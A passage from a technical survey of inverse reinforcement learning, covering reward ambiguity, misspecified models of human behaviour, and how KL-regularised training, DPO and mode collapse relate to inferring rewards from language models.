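Their other rule assumes that the reward at each time is a mixture of a few features, which the program has to discover. They tested the recovered rewards in two new grids, one with walls and one with cells that are hard to leave. In both, the resulting policies predicted the true optimal agent's behaviour better than those from a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method was at a disadvantage because it had to use one fixed reward for a demonstrator whose reward kept changing.

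In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the v that minimises the average squared reward over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. Exactly one reward satisfies this rule. They estimate the policy by behaviour cloning and then compute the reward from it. They prove that if the soft Q-function has two derivatives, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data with four state variables and about 16 times as much with 12. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate.

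These guarantees require the demonstrator to take every action with at least some minimum probability and to move around the states quickly enough. They concern the estimate's distance from the reward that the rule selects, not from the demonstrator's own reward. Belomestny and colleagues say their rule selects one reward to represent the feasible set and does not remove the ambiguity.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the feasible rewards instead. Like Ramachandran and Amir, they do this to minimise the expected loss. The feasible set is unbounded, so they first have to limit it. They show that a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive, so they limit the soft values, v, rather than the rewards. The limit is the same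 for v and −v, so v averages to zero and the average reward is log π(a|s).

This is the "trivial estimator" that Rawat and Rust warn against. Lazzati and Metelli justify it, but only when the observer has no idea what the demonstrator values and the demonstrator visits every state. When they reversed the effect of the direction keys in a simulated grid, the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

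A second demonstrator in the two-state environment shows how far such rules can be from the truth. Suppose moving is now free and the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for every step it begins in y. With β = 1, it chooses y as its next state 71% of the time, whichever state it is in. All three rewards below produce exactly this policy when γ is 0.9. Each column has a constant added so that staying in x is worth 0.

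| Step | True reward | Average reward, log π | Least-squares reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from x to y | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Stay in y | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Move from y to x | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

Suppose the two actions swap effects, so "move" leaves the agent where it is. A learner with the true reward goes to y and stays there. A learner with either of the other rewards ends up in x and chooses "move" forever, earning nothing.

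Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, as AIRL did for the disabled ant, would recover the true reward here up to a constant. But no state-only reward can explain the first demonstrator, which stayed 73% of the time in both states because moving was penalised. Under a state-only reward, it would have tended to leave whichever state was worse.

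## When the model of behaviour is wrong, 2016–2026

Suppose a person can have a reward of 2 now or a reward of 3 in the next period, and values anything in the next period at half its size. The later reward is then worth 1.5 today, so with β = 1 the person takes the first reward about 62% of the time. An observer knows β and the size of the first reward, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The choices imply that the later reward is worth 0.5 less today than the first, or 1.5. The observer divides this by 0.9 and gets a later reward of 1.67 instead of 3, and so wrongly concludes that the person likes the first reward better.

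The observer's model fits the record perfectly, so more choices of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Offering both rewards at once would expose the mistake, because the person would take the larger one 73% of the time but the observer would predict 42%. Several rewards may fit the same behaviour even when the behavioural model is right, but when it is wrong, the true reward may not be among them.

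### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

An obvious remedy is to infer the behavioural model from the data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot work in general, and their construction is simple. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, and they let the observer know what the person would do in every situation. The observer then looks for a reward and a planner that together produce this behaviour. If someone always orders tea and never coffee, at least three pairs fit:

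- The person prefers tea and picks what they prefer.
- The person prefers coffee and picks what they like least.
- The person cares about neither and orders tea by reflex.

We can construct an explanation like the second for any behaviour by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a planner that reverses it back. A perfect minimiser of −R acts the same as a perfect maximiser of R in every environment, so we cannot tell them apart from any record of behaviour.

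The choice between these two explanations does not matter for prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and we can use either. But a helper has to choose between them, and a helper who accepted the second explanation would bring the tea drinker coffee.

Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to compute the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines of code to the policy gives the reflex explanation, which is therefore close to the simplest possible. The reversed pair needs only two more minus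 signs than the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the reflex one, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the true explanation would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In comments published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer of the submitted version objected that the paper had not justified this step, but later found the authors' defence convincing. The reviewer also objected to the constants in the theorems. If "close to the simplest" allows a large enough margin, an enormous number of pairs qualify, and finding the bad ones among them means little.

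A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program, so an explanation ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. The prior might therefore also strongly favour one explanation in the reversed pair. But which one is shorter depends on the programming language, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the shorter one is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*. Assuming that people act roughly in line with their goals rules out the coffee lover who always orders tea. It does not settle the opening example, because a person with either discount factor fits that assumption.

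Evidence about how a person decides can also help identify their reward when more than one fits their behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. The decision procedures differ, because one uses the cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour, so someone who could inspect the procedure could tell which reward Alice has. This requires knowing what the parts of the procedure represent, which is easy in a labelled computer program and much harder in a brain.

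### Writing down the bias, or learning it

In 2016, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman extended IRL to demonstrators with particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, by using Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases together. A hyperbolic discounter may set out for a large reward but stop at a smaller one on the way. A *sophisticated* discounter foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation, but a *naive* one does not. An observer who expects only random mistakes will interpret the naive discounter's repeated stops as a preference for the smaller reward.

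This approach fails if the true bias isn't on the observer's list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who tries to explain the missed deadline by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant that accepted this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

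Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the bias instead. They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy, and they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the reversed pair, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and it learned the planner from those. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started it with a planner trained to imitate optimal agents, and it then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

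The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases, and each of these six also had a noisy version. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred reward. Each column is an average over six demonstrators.

| Observer's planner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
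| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes softmax noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

When the researchers left out the optimal start, the last learning method collected about 0%. Data alone did not distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

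Learning the planner was safer than fixing it in advance, since neither learned version did badly in either column. But Shah, Gundotra and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. For noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's assumption was badly wrong, and its precision did not help. Noise mattered more than any of the biases here, partly because a biased agent without noise often still ends up at the best square, and the observer needs to know little more than which square that is.

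### When a known bias helps

Random mistakes can make a demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that systematic biases can do the same. In one of their grids, a rational agent always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted agent goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it otherwise. An observer who knows the agent is short-sighted can therefore tell the two cases apart, which would be impossible from watching the rational agent.

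Chan and colleagues simulated many biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, an optimistic agent overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a myopic one plans only a few steps ahead. They tested these agents in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the bias and its strength, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some strength at which the agent was more informative than a rational one. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

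The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. The observer typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than chance. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

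An observer who doesn't know about the bias is much worse off. If the short-sighted agent walks to the reward of 1, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that this reward cannot be much smaller than the other one. In Chan and colleagues' tests, this assumption sometimes led to worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

The opening example shows how data can make an observer worse off. Suppose the observer thinks the later reward is equally likely to be 3 or 1, and sees 100 choices, 62 of them for the first reward. With the correct discount factor of 0.5, the observer ends up with odds of about 46,000 to 1 in favour of 3, the true value. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 goes from even odds to about 530,000 to 1 in favour of 1, the wrong value, after seeing the same choices.

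A rough description of the bias may be enough to avoid this. In many of the tests, observers who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did observers who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and steep discounting. All the demonstrators were simulated and had one bias each, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

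### How much damage a small error can do

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an adversary can construct a small bias in behaviour that causes an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Making an imperfect behavioural model more accurate is therefore not guaranteed to improve the reward estimate. They also identified assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, and they checked their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

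The softmax rule shows how both results are possible. Suppose a person has two options, β is 1, and a bias makes them choose one option 0.1 percentage points more often. If they would otherwise choose it half the time, the estimated difference in reward changes by 0.004. If they would otherwise choose it once in a thousand times, it changes by 0.69. So a bias that affects only actions people avoid is hard to notice and can greatly distort the estimated reward. For such actions, the likelihood is almost flat as a function of the reward, so a small change in how often they are chosen moves its peak a long way.

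Many of Hong and colleagues' positive results rule this out by assuming *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards at some minimum rate everywhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems.

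Skalse and Abate measure error by how differently two rewards rank policies. Their distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. The plain numerical difference would be misleading, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically close but make opposite actions optimal.

They use this measure to derive an exact condition for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. The inferred reward is within a given distance of the true one if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within that distance. A person who follows the softmax rule but slightly overvalues sweet food would meet this condition. Outside trivial cases, the optimality model cannot guarantee a small error for any demonstrator, because optimal behaviour does not reveal the full ranking.

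The consequences depend on which part of the model is wrong.

**β.** An error in β is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the inferred reward, but it can do harm if the observer has fixed one of the rewards in advance. In the opening example, an observer who knows the discount factor but assumes that β is 0.25 infers a gap of 2 between the options instead of 0.5, and so infers that the later reward is 0. The observer still ranks the two options correctly as offered, but would be wrong about which reward the person would choose if both came at the same time.

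Any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee for all three models. Suppose a person can borrow 990 and repay 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the repayment costs 990 in present terms, so the loan has no net value and the person takes it half the time. An observer who assumes 0.98 puts the cost of repayment at 980 and expects the person to want the loan. To explain the person's indifference, the observer must infer a dislike of borrowing worth 10. If the other rewards at stake are around 1, this error outweighs all of them, and a loan a hundred times larger would make the error a hundred times larger.

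An error about the **transition probabilities** that the demonstrator expects has the same effect. In an example based on one of Skalse and Abate's, a person believes that the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to lead straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. The person might receive a reward of 1 for each outcome, or −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards average 1, so the behaviour is the same. An observer who thinks that the person expects firm ground will infer that the person likes stepping to the right. But if the second reward is the true one, the person would dislike every such step on firm ground.

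Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy, whatever their cause, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. If A is worth 0.01 more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. The two policies are almost identical, but the rankings are opposite. Someone this close to indifferent loses little if a helper picks the wrong option. Skalse and Abate accept that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but they show that requiring rewards to have a certain size does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which does not affect behaviour.

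### Options that the demonstrator did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options were available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that these errors can have catastrophic results.

Suppose a person values cake at 2, fruit at 1 and no dessert at 0, and the canteen has run out of cake. An observer who thinks cake is still on offer wants to know whether the person values it at 2 or −2. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, someone who likes cake would skip it 33% of the time, and someone who dislikes it would do so 96% of the time. To the observer, each lunch without cake therefore favours dislike by almost 3 to 1, and five such lunches favour it by about 200 to 1.

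If each dessert has its own reward, the observer still correctly estimates how the person compares fruit with no dessert, because of IIA. But in robotics, rewards usually depend on features that many options share. If the observer wrongly attributes the missing cake to a dislike of sugar, it will also underestimate the reward of every other sweet option.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

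The standard models assume that a demonstrator already knows what it wants and how to get it. But someone who has just joined a film service may need months to discover that they like thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, published in May 2026, analyses the case where an observer sees such a learner's actions but not their rewards.

The paper first assumes only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by assuming it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But, as with an optimal demonstrator, the observer may never find out how the other actions compare.

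The observer can learn more if the learner makes softmax choices based on its current estimates and these estimates approach the true rewards. In the long run, the observer can then recover the reward differences by taking logarithms of the overall choice frequencies. Suppose a viewer picks between two genres at random for the first 50 films, then learns that one is better by 1 unit and follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The difference estimated from the frequencies is about 0.47 after 100 films and 0.94 after 1,000.

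The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks to zero in this way, and extends the result to environments with many states by giving more weight to states that the learner visits often. The observer must know β, and the learner must try every action and eventually estimate the rewards perfectly. The paper acknowledges that perfect estimation is unrealistic for people. The bound is also weak when some actions are rare.

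### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, while Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model was often good enough. Both can be right, because a worst-case theorem can hold even if the inference goes badly wrong for only one reward and works for nearly all others. Experimental results are averages over the rewards that the researchers chose to include.

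Those choices left out the most dangerous cases. In their random environments, Chan and colleagues placed rewards in three of the ten states and allowed four values for each. In the grids of Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, the reward depended only on the square. Neither design could include a huge immediate gain that a huge later loss exactly cancels, as in the loan example. The experiments also tested only biases the researchers had thought of. Even on average, assuming Boltzmann rationality by default did badly when the demonstrator had a strong bias of another kind.

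Skalse and Abate explain how to turn a worst-case guarantee into a probabilistic one. Suppose we can describe a set of rewards that has a 95% chance of containing the true one, and the program always returns a reward from this set if one fits the behaviour. If the behavioural model is robust within the set, the inferred reward will be close to the true one with a probability of at least 95%. In the loan example, if every payment is limited to 10, assuming 0.98 instead of 0.99 causes an error of at most about 0.1 per loan. The observer needs other knowledge of the person to set this limit, because a loan on those terms doesn't change the person's behaviour, whatever its size.

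## Language models trained towards exp(R), 2017–2026

An observer of people has to guess how their preferences produce their behaviour. For many language models, the training objective specifies this relationship, at least in principle, because its exact optimum is a version of the exp(R) distribution. Here exp(R) is the target engineers set for training, rather than a theory of error or a neutral guess from limited facts, so it describes the model's behaviour accurately to the extent that training succeeds.

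### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A trajectory τ is a complete answer, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual stages of training in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It then learns to imitate answers written by experts, which is behaviour cloning.

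The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train programs to play Atari games, and language-model developers soon adopted the idea. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a student asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising and promising a new date, and another, saying that the student was busy and the professor has to deal with it. People can easily tell which answer is better, although few could write a formula for politeness.

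The developers assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, with an inverse temperature of 1. They train a neural network, the *reward model*, to output a reward R for any answer to any prompt, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This method infers rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it has the same ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues note that many rewards fit equally well unless the analyst already knows the reward of one reference answer.

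Because the inverse temperature is fixed, more careful people with the same preferences would produce larger rewards, so the same training settings would change the language model more.

### The optimum of the training objective

A model trained only to maximise this reward may drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage:

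J(π) = expected R − (1/β) × KL(π, π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the KL divergence from π to π_ref. A large β means a weak penalty. Most papers on language models use the letter β for the penalty's weight, so their β is the inverse of this one.

To find the best policy, define a target distribution:

π\*(τ) = π_ref(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(τ) exp(βR(τ)), summed over all answers.

The divergence from any policy π to this target is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log π − log π_ref − βR + log Z. The first two terms make up KL(π, π_ref), so

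KL(π, π\*) = KL(π, π_ref) − β × expected R + log Z = log Z − βJ(π).

Rearranging gives J(π) = (1/β)[log Z − KL(π, π\*)]. Since Z does not depend on π, maximising the objective means minimising the divergence to π\*. The unique best policy is π\*, and its score is the soft value (1/β) log Z. If π_ref is uniform, the penalty reduces to the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy methods.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) stated the identity for language models.

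In random environments, exp(R) is biased towards gambles. This bias does not arise when a model only writes an answer, because adding a given token always produces the same longer text. However, a model that searches the web or talks to a customer faces uncertain responses. If the penalty applies only to the model's own tokens, the optimal policy in these settings follows soft values weighted by π_ref, as in the maximum causal entropy policy, rather than exp(R) over whole transcripts.

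### Why the reference policy matters

Suppose the student's question could get a blunt answer, a polite answer, or a complete answer that is polite and also proposes a new date. The reference policy produces the blunt answer 70% of the time. The table shows the optimum for two values of β, and what an observer would infer at β = 1 with and without the reference policy.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | log(π\*/π_ref) | log π\* alone | Optimum, β = 4 |
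|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.7 | 0 | 0.353 | −0.68 | −1.04 | 0.002 |
| Polite | 0.2 | 1 | 0.274 | 0.32 | −1.29 | 0.035 |
| Complete | 0.1 | 2 | 0.373 | 1.32 | −0.99 | 0.962 |

With β = 1, the weights π_ref exp(R) are 0.700, 0.544 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 1.983. Dividing the optimal policy by π_ref and taking logarithms recovers the correct reward differences of one unit. An observer who ignores π_ref would conclude that the blunt answer is better than the polite one and almost as good as the complete one, when it is so frequent only because π_ref favours it. At β = 4, the complete answer has about 96% of the probability, and ignoring π_ref no longer reverses the order, although the inferred differences are still wrong.

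The reference policy also changes how near-copies count. Suppose the complete answer comes in ten wordings, and π_ref divides the answer's 10% among them. At β = 1, the ten wordings together still get 37.3%, the same as the single answer did. With an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy, the split would raise the complete answer's share from 67% to 95%, which is the red bus and blue bus problem again.

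### Direct preference optimisation

Solving the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(τ) = (1/β) log[π\*(τ)/π_ref(τ)] + (1/β) log Z.

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*, which we can compute from the two policies' probabilities. Computing Z requires a sum over every possible answer, but Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

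*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this cancellation to train a language model without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the implicit rewards of the policy being trained, then adjusts the policy to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This is an ordinary classification problem, with no reinforcement learning. The KL penalty still applies because the formula includes π_ref, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did as well as existing RLHF methods or better, with almost no tuning.

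At the start of training, the policy equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. Suppose people prefer the polite answer to the blunt one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of one unit. With β = 1, DPO has to multiply the policy's odds of writing the polite answer rather than the blunt one by e, from 0.29 to 0.78. The trained model therefore still writes the blunt answer more often, although most people prefer the polite one.

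This comparison determines only the odds between the two answers. A policy that gives 13% to the blunt answer, 10% to the polite one and 77% to the complete one also fits the comparison exactly. Its implicit reward for the complete answer is 2.7 units above that of the polite answer, even though nobody compared those two. The implicit reward of an answer outside the data depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO's generalisation compares with that of an explicit reward model.

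A token-level version followed in 2024. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation for a single token is

(1/β) log[π\*(token)/π_ref(token)] = reward of the token + V(text with the token) − V(text without it),

where V is the soft value weighted by π_ref. Suppose the polite and complete answers both begin with "Apologise" and the blunt one does not. The reference policy starts with "Apologise" 30% of the time and the optimum at β = 1 does so 65% of the time, so that token scores 0.77. Going on to the complete answer scores another 0.55, and the total is 1.32, as in the table.

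The token-level version therefore assigns credit within an answer, although people judged only whole answers. "Apologise" scores well because it makes a good ending more likely. A token's score differs from its reward by the two V terms, which are potential shaping. When the scores are summed over the whole answer, these terms cancel except for the soft value of the prompt, (1/β) log Z.

### Should a trained model stay random?

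Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the original model π_ref as a prior and exp(βR) as evidence, which makes π\* the posterior. On this view, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into a Bayesian update of π_ref. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring answer and loses the original model's variety.

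In 2021, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman rewarded a language model with 1 for any text that contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Countless different sentences would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra. The model still learned to produce nearly uniform text that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

Some alignment researchers replied in an online discussion that a good policy usually should not be random. They argued that a model should pick whatever action looks best on the information it has, just as someone who knows the shortest way through a maze has no reason to try longer ones. If a user wants ten different suggestions, the reward should depend on variety, for example by giving credit for a solution that works when the earlier ones have failed. They thought a penalty that keeps the model close to internet text was an odd way to get variety.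 They still found the penalty useful, because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

Defenders of the Bayesian view answered that nobody has a perfect reward. A reward model only has to be accurate on text that π_ref might plausibly produce, and the prior makes up for some of what the reward model leaves out. They also pointed out that the original distribution is valuable in itself for models meant to predict or to represent human knowledge instead of choosing actions.

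Much of the disagreement is about what the model is for and how far to trust its reward. The Bayesian argument also supports less optimisation than developers often use. Since exp(4R) is exp(R) to the fourth power, setting β = 4 amounts to updating four times on the same evidence, which is overconfident if that evidence is a faulty reward model. In any case, some randomness in the model's behaviour helps an observer infer the reward, as it does with any other demonstrator.

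### Does training reach the target?

Sampling from π\* does not require training. Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* suggests rejection sampling, which draws an answer from π_ref, accepts it with probability exp(β(R − R_max)), where R_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise tries again. For the student's question, this accepts 27% of drafts at β = 1 and 10% at β = 4. If π_ref wrote the only good answer once in a million attempts, a large β would require about a million drafts. Training does this computation in advance, but the trained model may differ from π\*.

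The difference is clearest when a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers use such rewards to train models on mathematics and code. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out what the target should be in this case. Every correct answer gets the same extra weight, e^β, so the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. If π_ref is correct 10% of the time, the target is correct 90% of the time at β = 4.4. As β grows, the target approaches the *filtered model*, which is π_ref with the wrong answers removed.

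Trained models often lose variety instead. Dymetman cites growing evidence that they become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a solution in many attempts, sometimes falling below the model they started from. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the objective has no exp(R) optimum, and a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers.

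The penalised objective has a problem when the network cannot represent π\*. The identity still holds, so the optimum is the representable policy with the smallest divergence to π\*. Dymetman compares one policy that is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference policy's mix of correct answers with another that is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. On Dymetman's figures, the objective favours the narrow policy once β exceeds about 16, because a large enough β makes five points of accuracy outweigh any fixed loss of variety.

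To test this, Dymetman used sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counted a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols matched. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference policy produced one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model had access only to the previous symbol, so it could not check the first symbol when generating the last. At β = 2, it still used about 19 sequences. At β = 5, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous symbol. At β = 10, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

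Dymetman found that the same kind of model could get much closer to the filtered model. But the version that covered the correct sequences best was correct only 39% of the time, so this model had to give up either variety or accuracy, and someone who only needs a correct answer might reasonably prefer the collapsed one. Collapse is harder to justify in a second test, where the model still collapsed at large β even though it could see all the earlier symbols and so could represent the target exactly. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem, so the outcome depended on where training started.

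### Collapse when the objective is expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the loss of variety by the way training reinforces answers. For a softmax policy that follows the gradient of expected reward, they prove that

rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and a wrong one has 10%. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1, but the update is 0.06 for the common one and 0.03 for the rare one, so the gap between them widens.

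Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is a slight overstatement. If the two correct answers were the only possible answers, both advantages would be zero and their probabilities would not change. The equation also describes an objective without a KL penalty.

Their experiments do include some regularisation. In one, an agent crosses a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to goal A and seven to goal B, so an agent sampling paths from the exp(R) distribution would reach A 83% of the time. After training with an entropy bonus, the agent went to A nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both goals early on.

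They also trained language models, with a KL penalty, on problems that have many valid solutions. As a remedy, they divided each reward by how often that outcome appeared in the current batch of samples, so rare solutions earned more. Sampling from the trained model then recovered 44% of the valid causal graphs instead of 16%, 90% of the valid three-dimensional structures instead of 32%, and 61% of the valid Boolean programs instead of 9.5%.

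The remedy also changes the distribution that the model is trained towards. Without a KL penalty, the model's probabilities converge to values proportional to the reward itself, as in Luce's ratio rule, rather than to its exponential. For a model trained this way, log(π/π_ref) is no longer the right formula for the reward.

### Why other theorems rule out collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If π_ref gives every answer some probability, then so does π_ref exp(βR)/Z, because an exponential is never zero. The proof is correct, but that probability may be far too small to matter. At β = 20, the blunt answer in the student example has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ under the optimum.

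Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) have a stronger result in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They represent an old behaviour and a new one as two bell-shaped clusters and study what share the old one keeps after training. Imitating only new examples drives its share to zero. Minimising the divergence from the policy to the target, as KL-penalised training does, leads to the correct share. However, they choose a target that includes the old behaviour and a model that can represent both clusters.

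A policy can collapse even though the optimum rules out no outputs. The theorems showing that collapse does not happen apply to the exact optimum, or to training with a model that can reach it. Dymetman's model either could not represent the optimum or did not find it. Sinha and colleagues' theorem concerns an objective with a different optimum.

The optimal target, π\*, can also concentrate on few answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the type of penalty helps determine the target. They find that the target tends to concentrate on few answers when the penalty is weak or when correct answers all earn the same reward. If two correct answers have equal rewards and π_ref produces one a thousand times as often as the other, π\* does too. If one answer's reward is higher by only 0.1, β = 50 multiplies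 its odds relative to the other by 148. Perfect training would reproduce both imbalances, so they change the target to one that includes several kinds of good answer.

An observer can correct for a narrow target because the formula for the implicit reward accounts for both π_ref and β. It is harder to correct for a model's failure to reach the target. In Dymetman's example at β = 10, the trained model produced 000 in 97% of cases and 111 in at most 0.5%. Both earned a reward of exactly 1, but if π_ref had made them equally likely, the formula would put the reward of 111 at least half a unit below that of 000.

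## Reading a reward out of a language model, 2024–2026

When training reaches its target, an observer who knows the reference policy can use the implicit-reward formula to recover a reward from a language model's probabilities. Researchers have recently applied this idea, and IRL more generally, to language models. Some infer a reward from written demonstrations to use in training. Others audit an existing model by inferring which reward shaped its behaviour.

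### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to imitate experts' answers by behaviour cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is also a special case of IQ-Learn, which computes both the policy and the reward from one soft Q-function.

The proof treats the network's raw scores for the next token as Q values, so that log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). There is no discounting, and adding a token always produces the same longer text, so each token's reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′). Without a penalty on the size of the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the average over the demonstrations of

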